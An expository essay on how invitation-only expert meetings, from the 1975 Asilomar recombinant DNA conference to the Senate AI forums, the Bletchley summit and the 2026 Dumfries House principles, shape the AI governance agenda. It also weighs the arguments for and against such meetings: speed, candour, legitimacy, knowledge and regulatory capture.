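# Closed expert meetings and the AI governance agenda

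## What a closed expert meeting is and how it can set an agenda

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and international agreements meant to steer how people make and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures and regulators write part of it, but many of its best-known texts came out of closed convenings, which are meetings that people may attend only by invitation, whether or not anyone later publishes the discussion. Examples include a researchers' conference on the Californian coast, a summit at a British country house, a series of forums in the US Senate and a gathering of company executives at the White House. A closed convening usually ends in an outcome text, such as a list of principles, a declaration, a pledge or a roadmap.

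These texts are rarely legally binding, but people still argue about them because they may affect the agenda. Agenda setting means influencing which problems and options decision-makers consider, rather than what they decide. A group that gets a minister to consider a new danger has set part of the agenda, even if the minister then does nothing about it.

### Selectivity and privacy

The word "closed" covers two restrictions. Selectivity limits who may attend, and privacy limits what outsiders may learn about the discussion. A meeting can have either without the other. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar, California. The conference was selective but not very private. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the programme and the participants' names, and the institute planned to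 post nearly all the talks, with each speaker's approval. By contrast, anyone may attend an open meeting of Alcoholics Anonymous, but by custom nobody tells outsiders who was there.

The difference matters because the two restrictions lead to different complaints. Livestreaming a meeting would let a voter hear what a chief executive told a senator, but it would not address a trade union's complaint that it was not invited. Inviting the union would resolve its complaint without telling the voter what was said.

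The best-known privacy rule for closed meetings is the Chatham House Rule, devised in 1927 by the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a London think tank known as Chatham House after its building. Participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. If a company scientist admits that a safety test is easy to cheat, another participant can publish the remark, provided that readers can't learn who made it or where that person works. An older wording also barred participants from saying that they had learned the information at one of the institute's meetings. Organisers who find the Rule too weak can hold an event off the record, which usually means that participants may report nothing.

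The Rule allows participants to share what was said but not who said it. Someone reading a summary may therefore learn that "some participants" objected to a proposal, but not whether they were regulators or the companies that the regulators oversee.

Diplomacy has its own form of closed expert meeting, the Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival countries meet without formally representing their governments. (Track I is official negotiation.) The usual example is the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. A physicist or a retired general can suggest an idea there that an ambassador could not, because the government at home can disown it. If the idea holds up in discussion, the participants take it to officials they know. They cannot make decisions at the meeting, but they can influence what officials consider afterwards.

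### How a meeting can set an agenda

Political scientists in the 1950s often measured power by seeing who won contested decisions. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses every dispute that never reaches a vote. They gave the example of a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting, then says nothing when it comes. The professor may fear looking disloyal, expect to be a minority of one, or think the institution would never act on the proposal. Nobody has overruled the professor and the minutes record no dispute, but the people who benefit from the policy avoid a challenge to it. Bachrach and Baratz concluded that people who can confine discussion to harmless subjects have power, even if they never win a vote.

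Raymond Wolfinger and other critics replied that nobody can count things that did not happen. They were partly right, because many subjects don't come up at any given meeting, and most of them were never likely to. A fair test for a closed meeting is whether somebody had a subject ready and tried to raise it, or whether the organisers knew it was a current issue and left it out.

John Kingdon studied the subjects that do get attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy, Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely independently. Specialists may favour a solution for years without a problem to apply it to. Then a disaster or a change of government opens a "policy window", and anyone with a developed proposal can link it to the problem before the window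 closes. If Kingdon is right, much of the value of a closed meeting is that it gives participants a written proposal to use when a window opens.

Peter Haas argued in 1992 that when a question is technical and uncertain, governments turn to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share certain values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and policy aims. An invitation-only conference can help to form one. Haas distinguished these communities from interest groups, whose members share a stake but not a body of knowledge. The distinction is less clear for experts whose careers depend on the outcome, and such experts are common at the meetings discussed here.

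An outcome text is what certain people agree on, about certain questions, starting from a certain draft, and outsiders judge it by whatever record reaches them. The organiser therefore has four means of influence:

- the guest list, which settles whose knowledge and whose interests are in the room;
- the programme, which settles which questions get a session and which get a coffee break;
- the draft text, since people with a plane to catch amend what is in front of them and seldom start afresh;
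- control of publication, which settles when outsiders can object, and to what.

None of this requires bad intent. Somebody has to book the rooms and write the first draft.

### The 1975 Asilomar conference

The Future of Life Institute chose Asilomar because of a meeting held there in February 1975. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met to decide whether and how to continue experiments on recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some of them feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

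The previous July, a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. It had also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to appoint an advisory body and devise guidelines. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) used tapes, archives and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Donald Fredrickson was an insider who had issued the first NIH guidelines as the agency's director, but his account is detailed enough to show all four means in use.

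Berg took suggestions for the guest list and made the final choice alone. About 90 guests were American and another 60 came from twelve other countries. They came as individual experts rather than as delegates of organisations. The organisers also invited sixteen journalists, who promised not to file stories until the conference was over.

The organising committee had put together nearly the whole programme in one sitting the previous September. Most of it was technical talks, and three working groups brought reports on particular kinds of experiment. The organisers had asked participants to concentrate on hazards and say little about the benefits of the research. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and described what a court might do to a laboratory whose organisms made someone ill. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists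 more determined to finish the job themselves.

That night the organising committee wrote a provisional statement, and by half past eight the next morning every participant had a copy. Berg had until noon, and when someone asked whether the meeting would vote on each paragraph, he said he would prefer something more informal. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, then forced a show of hands on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Later that morning, someone complained that the organisers had "prostituted" a working group's careful statement. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called a vote on the whole text. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen and James Watson. In Fredrickson's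 judgement, the statement came through with amendments and some damage, but kept the structure the committee had given it overnight. The committee also wrote the final version, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues state at the start of their *Report of the Organizing Committee*.

The committee had also decided in September to publish no proceedings. It kept tapes for an archive and forbade anyone to broadcast them. On 28 February, the first day journalists could publish, the new NIH advisory body held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Most outsiders could therefore first read about the text on the day it took effect. The statement is a clear example of Kingdon's ready-made solution, and Berg's committee had also helped create the policy window by asking for the advisory body seven months earlier.

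The participants agreed to match precautions to estimated danger. Researchers could restart most work behind physical barriers graded from minimal to high. They would add biological containment, an idea Brenner had championed, by using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Some experiments would have to wait. NIH did not substantially relax the arrangement until the end of 1978.

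### What the organisers left off the programme

According to *CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015), the organisers excluded biosecurity and ethics outright, and the participants barely discussed long-term ecological effects. How well does each topic meet the test of being a live subject that somebody kept out?

Public involvement is the clearest case. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, asking that the moratorium continue until the public had a part in the decision. Fredrickson found no formal discussion of the letter. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, records that Kenneth Quade, a citizen from Wisconsin, had also written to Berg that month to ask about the moral, legal and political side of genetic engineering.

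Weapons are a less certain case. Many people thought that the Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with the matter, and Matthew Meselson, the molecular biologist best known for campaigning against such weapons, was not at the meeting. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, a historical paper on the conference's absentees, links his absence to the neglect of the subject. But in May 1975 David Baltimore, one of the organisers, wrote from MIT (1975) to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the new technique could yield new agents of biological warfare. He said this had become evident "recently". The organisers may not have seen the risk in February, or they may have seen it but thought three and a half days too short to discuss it.

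A few weeks before the conference, Berg, one of its organisers, was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. The patent was relevant to the whole exercise, but it stayed out of the discussion. The zoologist and historian Cobb (2025) argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

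### Berg's defence and the critics' reply

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, acknowledged that the agenda was narrow and defended it. The planned experiments raised an immediate question about health hazards, whereas gene therapy, genetic screening and modified crops were still far off, and others could deal with them when they became "imminent and estimable". Berg also held that the conference had won the public's trust. The scientists had raised the alarm against their own interest, and more than a tenth of the attendees were journalists, who were free to criticise everything once the meeting closed. Congress passed no restrictive law, and after hundreds of millions of experiments nobody had documented a public health hazard from the technology.

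Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha think that postponing the wider questions did lasting damage. They argue that scientists first narrow the question to the risks they understand best, and the public must then defer to them as the experts on those risks. When people later raise other concerns, officials treat the objection as ignorance of the science. The narrow framing persisted after the meeting. American regulators went on to approve the release of modified crops with little further deliberation, and activists had to sue to obtain environmental reviews that the law already required. Jasanoff and colleagues want outsiders present when the agenda is set, because by the time of the decision the damage is done. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*,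 adds that the conference's real legacy is the habit of scientific self-regulation, which gave scientists autonomy in the short run but later led to distrust.

The record supports the critics on trust. Fredrickson, who admired the conference, described half a decade of hearings, local battles and draft bills after it. Berg later gave a less noble motive than openness. *Trust in Science*, a paper on bans in gene editing, quotes a 2008 essay in which he recalled a fear that public debate would place "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology.

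It is harder to show that Asilomar set the wider agenda. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that American debate between 1975 and 1977 moved away from the ethics of altering human beings and towards the accidental release of microbes, which the organisers had emphasised. But the debate also covered public involvement and the autonomy of science, which the organisers had left off the programme. The later revolt against genetically modified crops had other sources, including European anger over the handling of mad cow disease. The organisers therefore seem to have had considerable control over the first set of rules but less over the debates that followed.

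Berg did not think the model would generalize. He wrote that it worked because the issue was sudden, the scientists had raised it themselves, and entrenched opposition had not had time to form. He expected acrimony and deadlock where economic self-interest or deep ethical conflict was already present. An AI meeting that includes company executives involves such self-interest from the start.

### The anniversary meeting of February 2025

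Fifty years later, Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute brought about 300 people to Asilomar for a conference. Luis Campos, the Rice historian who led the planning, told them that people remember the 1975 meeting in three competing ways: as a model of ethical self-government, as a needless disruption of good science, or as an elitist attempt to escape regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

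The organisers relaxed their control over all four means of influence. They invited social scientists, artists, activists and members of Indigenous groups, and about a fifth of the guests were young researchers. The programme had five broad themes, including biological weapons, and people could move between sessions. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released*, participants spent three months drafting and revising texts, rather than having a committee write a statement overnight. The 27 texts that at least a tenth of them endorsed became public. The organisers called these texts "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing to every word.

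Cobb, who was there, noticed that participants still didn't debate some large subjects, including the genetic modification of human embryos, gene drives (which spread an engineered trait through a wild population), and experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Yet the organisers had expressly flagged the virus experiments, and critics of gene drives were among the guests. This qualifies Bachrach and Baratz's argument, because a subject's absence from the discussion is weak evidence that an organiser excluded it unless somebody tried to raise it, as Science for the People did with its letter.

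The wider meeting also produced weaker texts. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) explains the difference using speech act theory, the study of what people do by saying things. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into a rule. The 2025 texts were entreaties, which are requests to other people. Signing an entreaty doesn't commit the signer to do anything, so a regulator has nothing to ratify.

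The two conferences differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show that openness weakens a meeting. The scientists in 1975 had one question to settle and a moratorium they wanted to end. Michael Imperiale, who helped lead the AI sessions in 2025, told Michigan Public (2025) that a "very tiny number of people" did this work in those days and could keep it more or less under control, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread.

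Attendance also remained selective. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, ran an account by one of the young invitees, who found that most participants still effectively worked in biotechnology.

AI organisers have had the same four means at their disposal. Their main closed meetings between 2015 and 2023 were these:

| Date | Meeting | Host | Size | Outcome text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
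| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference | Future of Life Institute | Fewer than 100 people | Open letter on research priorities |
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference on beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute | About 155 people | 23 Asilomar AI Principles |
| July 2023 | White House meeting with AI companies | Biden administration | Seven companies | Voluntary commitments |
| September–December 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forums | Four US senators, led by Chuck Schumer | Nine forums, more than 150 people | Policy roadmap (May 2024) |
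| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | UK government | 28 countries and the European Union, with companies and other guests | Bletchley Declaration |

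## The case for small, private meetings

In a speech in June 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, argued that the Senate needed more than ordinary hearings on AI. At a hearing, witnesses read opening statements, then each senator asks questions for five minutes, often on a different subject from the last. Schumer thought Congress would never reach good policy that way, and that by the time it acted "AI will have evolved into something new". In the speech, which Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he proposed putting developers, executives, scientists, workers and national security experts in one room, "doing years of work in a matter of months". The guests would argue with each other while "senators and our staffs and others just listen", as he told an audience at IBM that July, according to VentureBeat.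 Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills.

Schumer's case runs together several arguments that other organisers have made separately:

- events move faster than open consultation;
- only the people who build or regulate AI systems have the necessary information and can commit to act;
- people speak more freely off the record;
- a small group can finish a text;
- rivals will meet in private when they would not meet in public.

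The arguments for small, private meetings are best considered separately, because a reason to exclude the press may not justify excluding a trade union, and vice versa.

### Speed

Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, agreed with Schumer about speed. After the first forum, in September 2023, she said it was speeding up her committee's work because the committee was getting so much input from key players (Axios, 2023).

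But Schumer's complaint about hearings was about their format. Twenty-two guests could talk around a table for the same six hours with cameras in the room. Schumer seems to have partly accepted this, since he told reporters the same day that later forums could be open to the public.

Speed is a better argument against consulting everyone. In an open consultation, a government publishes a draft, waits weeks for comments and then has to read them. An organiser with a guest list can hold a meeting next month. The need for speed can therefore justify inviting only selected people, but only for a first round, because the organiser can consult more widely afterwards. Schumer also saw a danger in haste, saying that the European Union had gone too fast on AI law and was having to pull back.

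### Information and the power to commit

Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who led the forums with Schumer and two other senators, said the first one was meant to gather as much information as possible from the business community, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023). This is a serious reason, because in 2023 a few companies knew how they had trained the largest models, what their own tests had found and what they planned to build next, and a senator could not look most of this up. Schumer had said in June that even the experts weren't sure which questions policymakers should ask.

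A chief executive can also promise that a company will test a model before release, which a professor can only recommend. The molecular biologists at Asilomar in 1975 could make the same kind of promise because they were setting rules for their own laboratories.

All this is a reason to invite companies, but it doesn't settle how many seats they should have. Schumer conceded this in his opening remarks. According to the Senate Democrats' text, he told the guests that Congress needed help from developers and also from sceptics, including people from labour and civil rights groups. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, based her claim to a place at the forum on expertise. She said in a statement to Axios that workers understand how to do their jobs "better than any boardroom or algorithm". The people who work in a hospital or a warehouse have information about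 what happens when it adopts an AI system that the developer lacks.

The discussion doesn't usually require privacy either, unless guests are disclosing trade secrets or describing a weakness that an attacker could use. At the first forum, each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports, based on an account from someone in the room, that Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised existential risks, Zuckerberg discussed open-source models, and IBM's chief executive opposed licensing. These remarks would not have surprised anyone who followed the speakers' public statements.

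### Candour

After that meeting, Schumer told reporters that the participants had "talked to each other unvarnished", according to the Senate Democrats' transcript. Of the five arguments, candour most directly supports privacy. An executive who admits in public that a safety test is weak can be quoted by journalists, competitors and any lawyer who later sues the company. An official who admits that the regulator doesn't understand the technology has a similar problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the White House, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they needn't stick to public talking points. He added that "there's no accountability for what's said", and called it a trade-off. Researchers have studied whether privacy does make people more candid, for example among central bankers.

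The Future of Life Institute dealt with the trade-off by leaving the choice to the speaker. Its confidentiality rule for the 2017 Asilomar conference was called "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Under this rule, Conn explains, the institute posted videos and slides only if the speaker approved. A company researcher could therefore give a talk and decide afterwards whether to make it public. The institute expected to post almost everything, so few of the formal talks can have needed protection. The rule may have mattered more in the breakout sessions, for which the published schedule gives only the times.

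The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, has a stricter rule, which protects speakers' identities much as the Chatham House Rule does and also covers conversations outside the formal sessions. Guests attend in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a country or institution. This makes it easier for them to be frank but harder to promise anything. An executive speaking personally does not commit the company, and would probably want a lawyer to check the wording before doing so. Organisers often cite candour and commitment together, although they call for different kinds of session.

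The Senate forums were less private than the closed doors suggested. Schumer told reporters that "one person" had proposed spending $32 billion on AI innovation. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and attended the forum, told them it was Schmidt, according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). For the second forum, Schumer's office published the participants' statements, which left mainly the discussion between guests private. The candour argument is about that discussion, so publishing the statements revealed nothing the organisers had a good reason to protect.

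### Finishing a text

Ten people can hear each other's objections in an afternoon. They form 45 pairs who might disagree, whereas 100 people form 4,950. This is the basic reason to think a small group is more likely to finish a document, and it is a reason to be selective about who attends.

Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, gave a more practical reason for inviting only about 100 people. According to Verdict, a business technology site, he said the venue was small. But the government had chosen the venue, and choosing a country house meant choosing a short guest list, so it still owed the people it left out a reason.

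A small group can agree on a text quickly. In September 2026, for example, King Charles invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland. Constantin (2026) reported in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that Ditchley then developed ten principles in confidential talks with participants and published them on 4 December. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, government, universities and charities contributed. An open consultation would have struggled to produce any agreed text from such a group in under three months.

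The principles they agreed on were broad. One asks for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", and another calls for a fair division of the technology's gains and losses. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is not to prescribe a system of regulation. Similarly, everyone at the first Senate forum raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government had a role in regulating AI, but no consensus emerged on licensing, testing or a new agency. A small group can finish a text much faster by leaving out a disagreement than by resolving it. Ditchley Foundation's *What Ditchley does and how* says that change comes from "personal relationships, not reports or declarations". If so, the principles may matter less than the acquaintances people made while writing them.

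### Bringing rivals together

The British government's best-known argument about the Bletchley guest list concerned China, which some politicians wanted to exclude. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, replied in a speech the week before the summit that there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. It is a good argument, but an odd one to use in defence of closed meetings, because Sunak was arguing for a longer guest list and announced the invitation in public.

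The argument supports privacy only where participants would face repercussions at home for being seen at the meeting or quoted from it. Track II dialogues exist for such cases. Before the Bletchley summit, Ditchley and the University of California, Berkeley, held a preliminary discussion with Chinese participants and leading AI researchers.

Companies and political parties are also rivals. Danica Kirka of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), wrote that the King can use his prestige to bring people together away from the tensions of party politics. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said the gathering would have been impossible without the King's "unique convening power". But the executives came to Buckingham Palace for a publicised reception, so they were evidently willing to be seen with their competitors. The King helped by being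 a host they would all accept. They may still have needed privacy to speak candidly, but that is the earlier argument about candour.

### What Elster and Chambers would allow

Political theorists were writing about closed meetings long before the first AI summit. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) compares the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which wrote the US constitution in secret, with the French assembly of 1789–91, which debated in front of noisy public galleries. Jon Elster, a political theorist at Columbia University, distinguishes arguing, in which people try to persuade each other with reasons, from bargaining, in which they use threats and promises.

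An audience makes open bargaining embarrassing. Delegates are reluctant to say publicly that they want a clause because it will make them richer, so they claim that it serves the common good, and then they have to accept some of what the common good requires. Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". But an audience also encourages grandstanding and makes it humiliating to back down. In private, people bargain more, but the arguments they do make are better. James Madison recalled long afterwards that the Philadelphia delegates had felt free to drop an opinion once they no longer believed it. The political philosopher Brian Kogelmann, quoted by the Independent Institute, argues similarly that the public cannot tell who changed sides if it sees only the outcome.

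Elster therefore recommended combining closed committees with open plenary debates in his 1995 essay, *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, because total secrecy encourages partisan interests and vote-trading, while full publicity encourages grandstanding. He also thought that an ordinary legislature should not write the constitution, since it would protect its own powers. This condition is awkward for AI meetings because a company that helps draft the principles by which governments will judge it is in much the same position.

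Simone Chambers, then at the University of Toronto, reached a related view in "Behind Closed Doors" (2004), which separates two benefits of having to justify oneself. The Socratic benefit is that people think more clearly when they must give reasons and answer objections. The democratic benefit is that people who must satisfy a wide public look for reasons that the public could share. Closed meetings can provide the Socratic benefit, often better than a mass audience, which tempts speakers to pander. They are bad at providing the democratic benefit, because participants may settle for reasons that satisfy only each other. This risk is greatest when all the participants have the same interest, since none of them will object.

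Chambers would thus allow people to meet in private only if they are prepared to give "reasons and justifications for behind closed door deliberations", as she told the news site IVN. Kogelmann is more favourable to closed meetings, but *Secret Government* (2021) also requires accountability to some outside body and a particular way of choosing the participants. John Ferejohn, another political theorist, accepts in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk* that experts sometimes have to work out policy in closed sessions, but warns that such sessions can be "abusive to the interests of those outside the chamber".

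Most of this theory is about representatives. The senators at Schumer's forums fit it reasonably well, because voters could remove them and any bill would need a public vote. The executives at Dumfries House answer to boards and shareholders, so the theory gives their private discussions much weaker support.

### Company seats and secret drafts

None of the five arguments justifies a guest list made up mainly of companies. The arguments about information and commitment come closest, but they only justify inviting companies, not giving them a majority. The argument about candour may even count against a majority. Frank discussion is less useful when everyone shares the same opinion, and union officials or independent researchers can effectively challenge executives only if there are enough of them in the room to be heard.

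Selectivity itself is harder to object to, and people who want less company control over AI also practise it. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, hosted *AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition* at the Palace of Westminster on 20 November 2026. The invitation-only conference was about giving workers a say inside frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models. The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford and the Center for Labor and a Just Economy at Harvard Law School convened it. Democratic Intelligence, which coordinated the day, offered 100 places to policymakers, lab staff, unions and scholars, about as many as Clifford had for Bletchley. It published the speakers' names in advance, including a national officer of the Communication Workers Union and Spain's labour minister, and planned to end the day with a public pledge.

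The organisers kept their list short for the usual reasons. A room holds only so many people, and a pledge requires a group that can agree on it. Their use of the format makes it hard to argue that an invitation list is illegitimate in itself, though it doesn't refute the complaint that executives have too many seats elsewhere. The dispute then becomes about who draws up the list and whether others can see it.

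Secret drafting has a little more support. People working towards a compromise need to try out wording they may withdraw the next day, which would be difficult if every version were published. But this argument applies only to early drafts. Once the group has a text it is willing to defend, the organisers can publish it without revealing who proposed which sentence, so candour no longer requires secrecy. The need for speed justifies a short comment period, but not skipping it altogether. The Philadelphia convention, which theorists often cite in favour of closed meetings, kept its debates secret but then published the whole constitution as a proposal. It had no force until conventions in nine states had ratified it, and Americans spent months attacking and defending it in print.

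## The case against them, and the demand for public rules

Americans outside the Philadelphia convention could reject its text through ratification. People outside the closed AI meetings have mostly had no such chance, but critics of the meetings object to more than that. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) described a lunch on 29 September 2026 at which President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, meaning public promises by companies that no law enforces. Austin complained that a few executives and officials were making such decisions "without any form of political accountability", and that everyone in the room had financial or political reasons to speed AI up. Congress could address the first complaint by voting on the accord, but not the second, because the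 companies would still have helped to decide how the government treats them.

Critics of closed meetings tend to conflate four objections: the people affected have no say (legitimacy), the guests don't know enough about harms already happening (knowledge), companies shape the rules they will have to follow (capture), and a published consensus makes contested choices look settled (framing). Each objection depends on different facts, and a remedy for one may not address another.

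### Legitimacy

The legitimacy objection holds only if a meeting settles something, or narrows the options so far that whoever decides later has little left to choose. Outsiders must also lack a good way to change the result before it affects them. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Schumer's forums, because any bill would still have needed a public vote. It applies better to the White House accord. The accord isn't legally binding, but Austin points out that it appeared to give federal approval for the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards together. The companies had been calling antitrust law the biggest obstacle to doing that, and Congress had not voted to remove that obstacle.

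Austin also cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. These figures show that policy differs from public opinion, but not that closed meetings caused the difference. Trump had won an election and had publicly threatened companies that tried to slow down, and he could have signed the same accord in public.

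The objection is harder to answer between countries, because voters in Ghana can remove their own government but not the one that hosts the summit. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation. They object to organisers who invite these countries to the sidelines of a meeting or ask them to sign an agreement others have already drafted. They want rotating leadership, regional working groups with real power to decide, and travel funding.

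Their own survey includes a case that complicates their argument, however. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but none of the five had signed it by July 2025. They may have had domestic reasons, or they may have had little influence in the negotiations. A government that helps start a process is better placed than one that joins the drafting later. Okolo and Raji give the example of Rwanda, which hosted an AI summit in April 2025 that drew more than 2,000 delegates. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the summit's declaration.

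The usual reply to the legitimacy objection is that unions and charities are unelected too. This is correct, and critics sometimes pass over it too quickly. Union leaders generally answer to their members, but many workers belong to no union. Charities answer to their trustees and, in practice, their donors. Inviting either to a summit doesn't give the public a vote. Both are still worth inviting because they know things and will disagree with the other guests, but these reasons concern the knowledge and capture objections rather than legitimacy.

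In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford and a leading designer of citizens' assemblies, offers a plan for including the public directly. The members of a citizens' assembly are ordinary residents chosen by lot. They are unelected, like the guests at a closed meeting, but an organiser who draws names by lot lacks the power that makes a guest list suspect, which is to choose people for their opinions. Even some people in the industry accept the basic complaint. Rose, who works on AI at IBM but wrote in a personal capacity, says of building the future in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that "we are doing it without the people we are building it for".

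### Knowledge

The guests could all be elected politicians and still be ignorant. The knowledge objection holds only if the people left out know something relevant to the text that the guests are unlikely to learn by reading and that would have changed what they wrote.

*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) describes a dispute that meets all three conditions. Researchers had found that facial recognition systems had trouble recognising Black people. Microsoft and other companies treated this as a fault to repair and promised better accuracy across skin tones. Nabil Hassein, a technologist and organiser, asked who would benefit if automated systems could reliably identify Black people. A more accurate system may be more dangerous for people whom the police already watch closely. A group of engineers who had all the error rates could easily miss this danger, because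 the error rates would not show it.

They also describe the AI ethics board of Axon, the company formerly called Taser, which sells body cameras to police forces. Its members included roboticists, computer vision experts, privacy researchers, police officers and criminologists. The list covers a fairly broad range of expertise but does not include the people the cameras film.

A more general version of the objection concerns the networks organisers recruit from. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied people drawn together by effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly in ethics) and the study of threats to human survival. They argue that this group now forms a single epistemic community, in roughly Haas's sense. Web forums, career advice, forecasting,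 research papers and prize competitions hold it together and spread its moral convictions along with its claims about AI. Its members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

If that is right, a guest list can look more varied than it is. A lab researcher, a professor and a think-tank analyst may appear to be independent witnesses even though they learned the subject from the same forums and depend on the same donors. Their agreement would then count for less. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the community, not to audit guest lists, so a critic of a particular meeting would still have to show that its guests came from this community and that their shared background made them overlook something. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 also shared a background, which was mostly an advantage in judging the hazards of recombinant DNA. Transformer's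 *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the trade-off fairly: by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Defenders of narrow meetings can also say, as Berg did, that nobody can discuss everything in two days. A summit about future dangers needn't invite a specialist in welfare fraud algorithms if another forum with comparable influence takes up present harms. In 2023 the British government disagreed on this point with the civil society groups (unions, charities and rights organisations) that wrote open letters about Bletchley. The division between present and future harms is also less clear than it was. Austin cites the companies' own warnings about human extinction, then lists cyberattacks, effects on mental health and risks to children as harms that have already arrived.

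The other common reply is that companies have the knowledge. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Daly accepts that the people who build the models have good reason to weigh in on their use, but adds that a teacher deciding whether a tool belongs in the classroom does too. The figure is a strong reason to include model builders in a meeting on how to test models, but a much weaker reason to include them in a meeting on schools.

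### Capture

Capture happens when a rule-making process comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to regulate. Company attendance at a meeting is consistent with capture but doesn't establish it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, proposed a demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). It requires a critic to say what the public interest was, show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted to cause that shift. For a meeting's outcome text, this would normally mean comparing an early draft with the final one and finding out who asked for the changes.

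Few critics of AI meetings can show that capture has happened, so they point to missing checks instead. Austin describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. The companies say they modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. But a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises the brokers' body, and nobody would supervise the AI one. Görgen (2026) similarly complained in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the White House accord, signed two days earlier, gave no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. These gaps would make capture easier and harder to correct, but they aren't evidence that it has happened.

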